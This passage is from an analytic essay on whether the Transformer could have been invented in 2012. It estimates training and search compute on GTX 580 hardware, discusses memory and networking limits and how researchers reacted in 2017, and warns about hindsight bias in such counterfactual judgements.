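All six techniques came after 2012. The substitutes for Adam and byte-pair encoding would have done reasonably well, but the substitute for attention is a different kind of method. The data is a smaller problem, because the proceedings of the European Parliament already supplied close to two million of the German-English training set's roughly 4.5 million sentence pairs in 2012.

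Some of these ideas now sound as if they came easily. In SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*, Cho recalls that an intern, Dzmitry Bahdanau, arrived one morning and explained attention to him on paper, and that he sensed immediately it would work. He may well have, but he was speaking after attention had been widely adopted, and people seldom tell stories about ideas that gave them the same feeling and then failed.

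### How the Transformer's inventors searched

USC Viterbi's *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* says that Ashish Vaswani began working on the Transformer in 2016, looking for a single model that could handle text, images and other kinds of data. The paper came out in June 2017, so the project took between six and 18 months.

A footnote to the paper records who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, in which the elements of one sequence attend to each other. Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed the methods for computing attention and marking word order, and the use of several attention "heads" in parallel. Niki Parmar tuned and tested "countless model variants". Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez replaced the team's first code with new software, which greatly improved the results and sped up the research.

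Shazeer told The Batch's *AI Transformed* that LSTMs had frustrated him because the chips of the time did arithmetic quickly but moved data slowly. An LSTM spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory unless it processes many examples at once, but then those examples fill the memory. He overheard colleagues in a hallway talking about replacing LSTMs with attention and joined them. He also said he had wasted a lot of time in his first years in deep learning on things that could never work because they were computationally inefficient.

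That motive was weaker in 2012. A GTX 580 could do about 8 FLOP in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, compared with about 13 for the P100 GPUs that trained the Transformer. So better hardware made the search cheaper and gave researchers a stronger reason to start it.

At an event NVIDIA hosted in 2024, Llion Jones said that the Transformer team had begun removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and that to their surprise it got better. This fits badly with the tidy sequence of steps in Gwern's imagined history, because at some point the team had a more complicated and worse model. A finished diagram of the Transformer doesn't show which parts they removed.

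The paper lists 18 variants of its smaller "base" model. The changes affected the model's score for translation into German on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones.

| Variant of the base model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Unchanged: six layers, eight heads | 25.8 |
| 16 heads | 25.8 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| One head | 24.9 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| Two layers | 23.7 |
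| Learned word-order markers instead of fixed ones | 25.7 |

These are the variants that helped to explain the finished model. The paper gives no scores for the more complicated versions that Jones described.

### The cost of the search on 2012 hardware

Vaswani and colleagues estimate that training the large model took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. They multiplied the training time of 3.5 days by eight P100s and by 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, their estimate of what each chip can sustain. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is the number of operations the chips could have done in that time, which is probably a good deal more than they did.

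A GTX 580 running at 30% of its peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about the share AlexNet reached, would need 560 days for that much arithmetic. This estimate is pessimistic because it reduces the GTX 580's rated speed but not the P100's. If both cards reached the same share of their rated speed, the run would take 168 days on the GTX 580.

The table gives the time on 100 cards for different development ratios. The ratios come from the project records of Moshi and LISA.

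| Development ratio | Time with the old cards at 30% | Time if both chips reach the same share |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the run alone | 5.6 days | 1.7 days |
| 6.5, Moshi's standard backbone | 37 days | 11 days |
| 40, Moshi's new speech model | 225 days | 67 days |
| 2,000, LISA | 31 years | 9 years |

The ratio of 6.5 is too low, because it comes from a team that followed a well-known design. The Transformer's published experiments alone used between 1.7 and 4.7 times the compute of the large run. The lower figure uses Barnett's estimate, and the higher one assumes each variant used as much compute as the base model. A ratio of 6.5 would therefore leave little compute for the "countless" other variants.

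A ratio of 40 is the most defensible single choice, since the Transformer was a new design too. The ratio of 2,000 is a useful warning, though it looks absurd, because Google's researchers could have run a search like LISA's on the Transformer's base model, which took 96 GPU-hours to train, compared with 120 for LISA's final run. Two thousand base runs would have used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 290 times the large run. At 290 times the large run, the search on the 2012 cards would have taken 4.4 years at 30%, or 1.3 years if both chips reached the same share.

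### What the calculation leaves out

The large Transformer would not have fitted on a GTX 580, which had at most 3 gigabytes of memory. Its 213 million parameters take up 0.85 gigabytes, and training with Adam also requires a gradient and two running averages for each parameter, for a total of 3.4 gigabytes. Engineers would have had to split the model between cards or use a simpler optimiser. The base model would have fitted, with room for small batches of text.

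The cards also have to communicate. If 100 of them share one run of 300,000 steps in 5.6 days, each step lasts 1.6 seconds. In each step, every card must send its corrections to the parameters, which take up 0.85 gigabytes. Sending them once over ordinary office gigabit Ethernet takes about seven seconds, so the run would take at least five times as long. Supercomputing centres had much faster networks in 2012, but they cost more. Slow networks would delay the search less than the final run, because a team can give each trial its own eight cards and run a dozen trials at once. A base run on eight cards would take ten days.

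The paper also lists the training compute of four earlier rival translation systems. Training each one once in every language for which the paper gives a figure would take about 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, as much as 24 large Transformers. Two were recurrent networks, one was convolutional and one used a mixture of experts, and all were sensible choices. If each had a development ratio of only 6.5, and a lab would have tried half of them before the Transformer, they add 1.2 years on the 100 cards. Finding attention, residual connections and the other missing ingredients would also have taken compute, but no good estimate of how much exists.

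Researcher time is the hardest item to estimate. The paper has eight authors, but the ingredients in the table came from several other groups between 2014 and 2016. A lab in 2012 could have hired eight good researchers, but not all the other groups whose work they would have needed. The team also wrote important new software, which depended on tools that did not exist in 2012.

### Whether anyone would have noticed

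A lab in 2012 with the finished recipe would easily have seen the benefit. On the 2014 French test set, the base Transformer scored 38.1 BLEU, while the best phrase-matching system scored 37.0. Gundlach and colleagues also found the Transformer well ahead of the LSTM in runs that would take a GTX 580 under an hour.

An early Transformer would have been much less convincing. In the paper's tests, using one attention head lowered the score by 0.9 points, removing dropout by 1.2 and using only two layers by 2.1. If the losses add up, a first attempt with all three faults would score about four points lower and fall behind the phrase-matching systems. Even the finished base model scored 1.1 to 2.5 points below all four neural rivals in French, though they had used 30 to 45 times as much compute. Only the large model beat them, with 41.8 (the paper's text gives 41.0). A team that looked only at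 its base model's French scores might have given up.

Reactions from 2017 are useful evidence because researchers had the working model in front of them. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 researchers in language processing. R. Thomas McCoy remembers that his research team decided not to look into Transformers because they were "clearly just a flash in the pan". Ellie Pavlick recalls a talk by Uszkoreit after which the main reaction was that "this is all just hacks". Christopher Potts says he missed the paper, and that even now it is hard to tell from reading it what would follow. But Nazneen Rajani remembers a reading group in which the students saw a turning point, while her supervisor, Ray Mooney, was unimpressed.

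These are memories from eight years later. People who admit they missed it are probably more reliable than people who recall seeing it coming, because hindsight bias leads people to remember having foreseen what happened. The inventors, at least, were confident at the time. In Google's August 2017 announcement, *Transformer*, Uszkoreit (2017) called self-attention particularly well suited to language understanding. Many others were convinced only after October 2018, when Google released BERT, a Transformer which was trained on large amounts of ordinary text and broke records on many language tasks.

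Whether the Transformer could have come earlier depends on which benefit the claim is about. A lab in 2012 could have shown a better translation system. To show that the same design would be the basis of general language models, it would also have needed more compute and the idea of training on ordinary text first.

### The verdict on the Transformer

The lab very probably could not have done all this within a year in 2012. The final run and a limited search were feasible, but only for a lab that already had most of the ingredients. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the estimate.

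| Assumption | Search on 100 GTX 580s |
|---|---|
| Ratio of 40, cards at 30% | 225 days |
| Both chips reach the same share of rated speed | 67 days |
| 2,000 trials the size of the base model | 4.4 years |
| Half of the rival designs count as well | 1.8 years |

Only two of the four are under a year, and none of them includes the missing ingredients.

The hardware problem eased quickly. Nvidia's K40, released in late 2013, had 12 gigabytes of memory, and Vaswani and colleagues rate it at 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. By their method of counting, 100 of these cards would have finished a search with a ratio of 40 in 29 days and a search with a ratio of 290 in seven months. So from 2014 on, a large company had the machines and lacked mostly ideas.

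Attention and Adam arrived at the end of 2014, byte-pair encoding for translation in 2015 and residual connections at the end of that year. A team that combined them promptly and needed another six to 12 months could have had something like the Transformer in the second half of 2016. A lucky team that found its own version of residual connections might have managed it in 2015. The Transformer could have come about one year earlier, or two with luck. In 2012 it was probably limited by compute, and after 2014 mostly by ideas. The two limits are hard to separate because researchers needed the machines of 2014 and 2015 to find some of the ideas.

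If somebody had sent the full paper back to 2012, the lab could have trained the base model at once and the large one after some engineering. That would have brought the Transformer forward by about four years instead of one, with roughly three of those years saved by skipping the search.

### Signs that a judgement has gone wrong

A published compute figure may count either the arithmetic a model needed or the capacity of the chips, and it is easy to apply the same penalty twice without checking which. The estimate of 560 GPU-days for the Transformer nearly included this mistake, and the correction changes the result by a factor of 3.3.

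The choice of development ratio is also suspicious when it gives exactly the expected answer. With a ratio of 6.5, the Transformer looks feasible in 2012 in little more than a month, and with 2,000 it looks impossible for a generation. A historian should choose the ratio based on how new the design was, before calculating the time.

Another possible sign of hindsight bias is evidence that includes only the winning design's predecessors. For the Transformer, such evidence would include attention and residual connections but leave out the convolutional systems that were competing for the same records. One remedy is for the historian to apply the same method to a failed idea from the same years. In October 2017 Hinton and two colleagues published capsule networks, a new design that attracted a lot of interest but has had little influence on the leading models. If the historian's method would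 also have picked out capsule networks as an obvious next step, it can't separate breakthroughs from plausible ideas, and it gives no reason to think researchers in 2012 could have done so.

A set of verdicts can look wrong even when each one seems reasonable. A historian who finds that ten out of ten advances could have come five years earlier has probably left out the time needed to search for each idea. One who finds that none could have come even a month earlier is probably counting every recorded failure toward the time needed. The estimates of how much earlier AlexNet and the Transformer could have come differ by about a year at most, but two cases are a small sample, and both estimates depend on assumptions that could be wrong by a factor of two or three.
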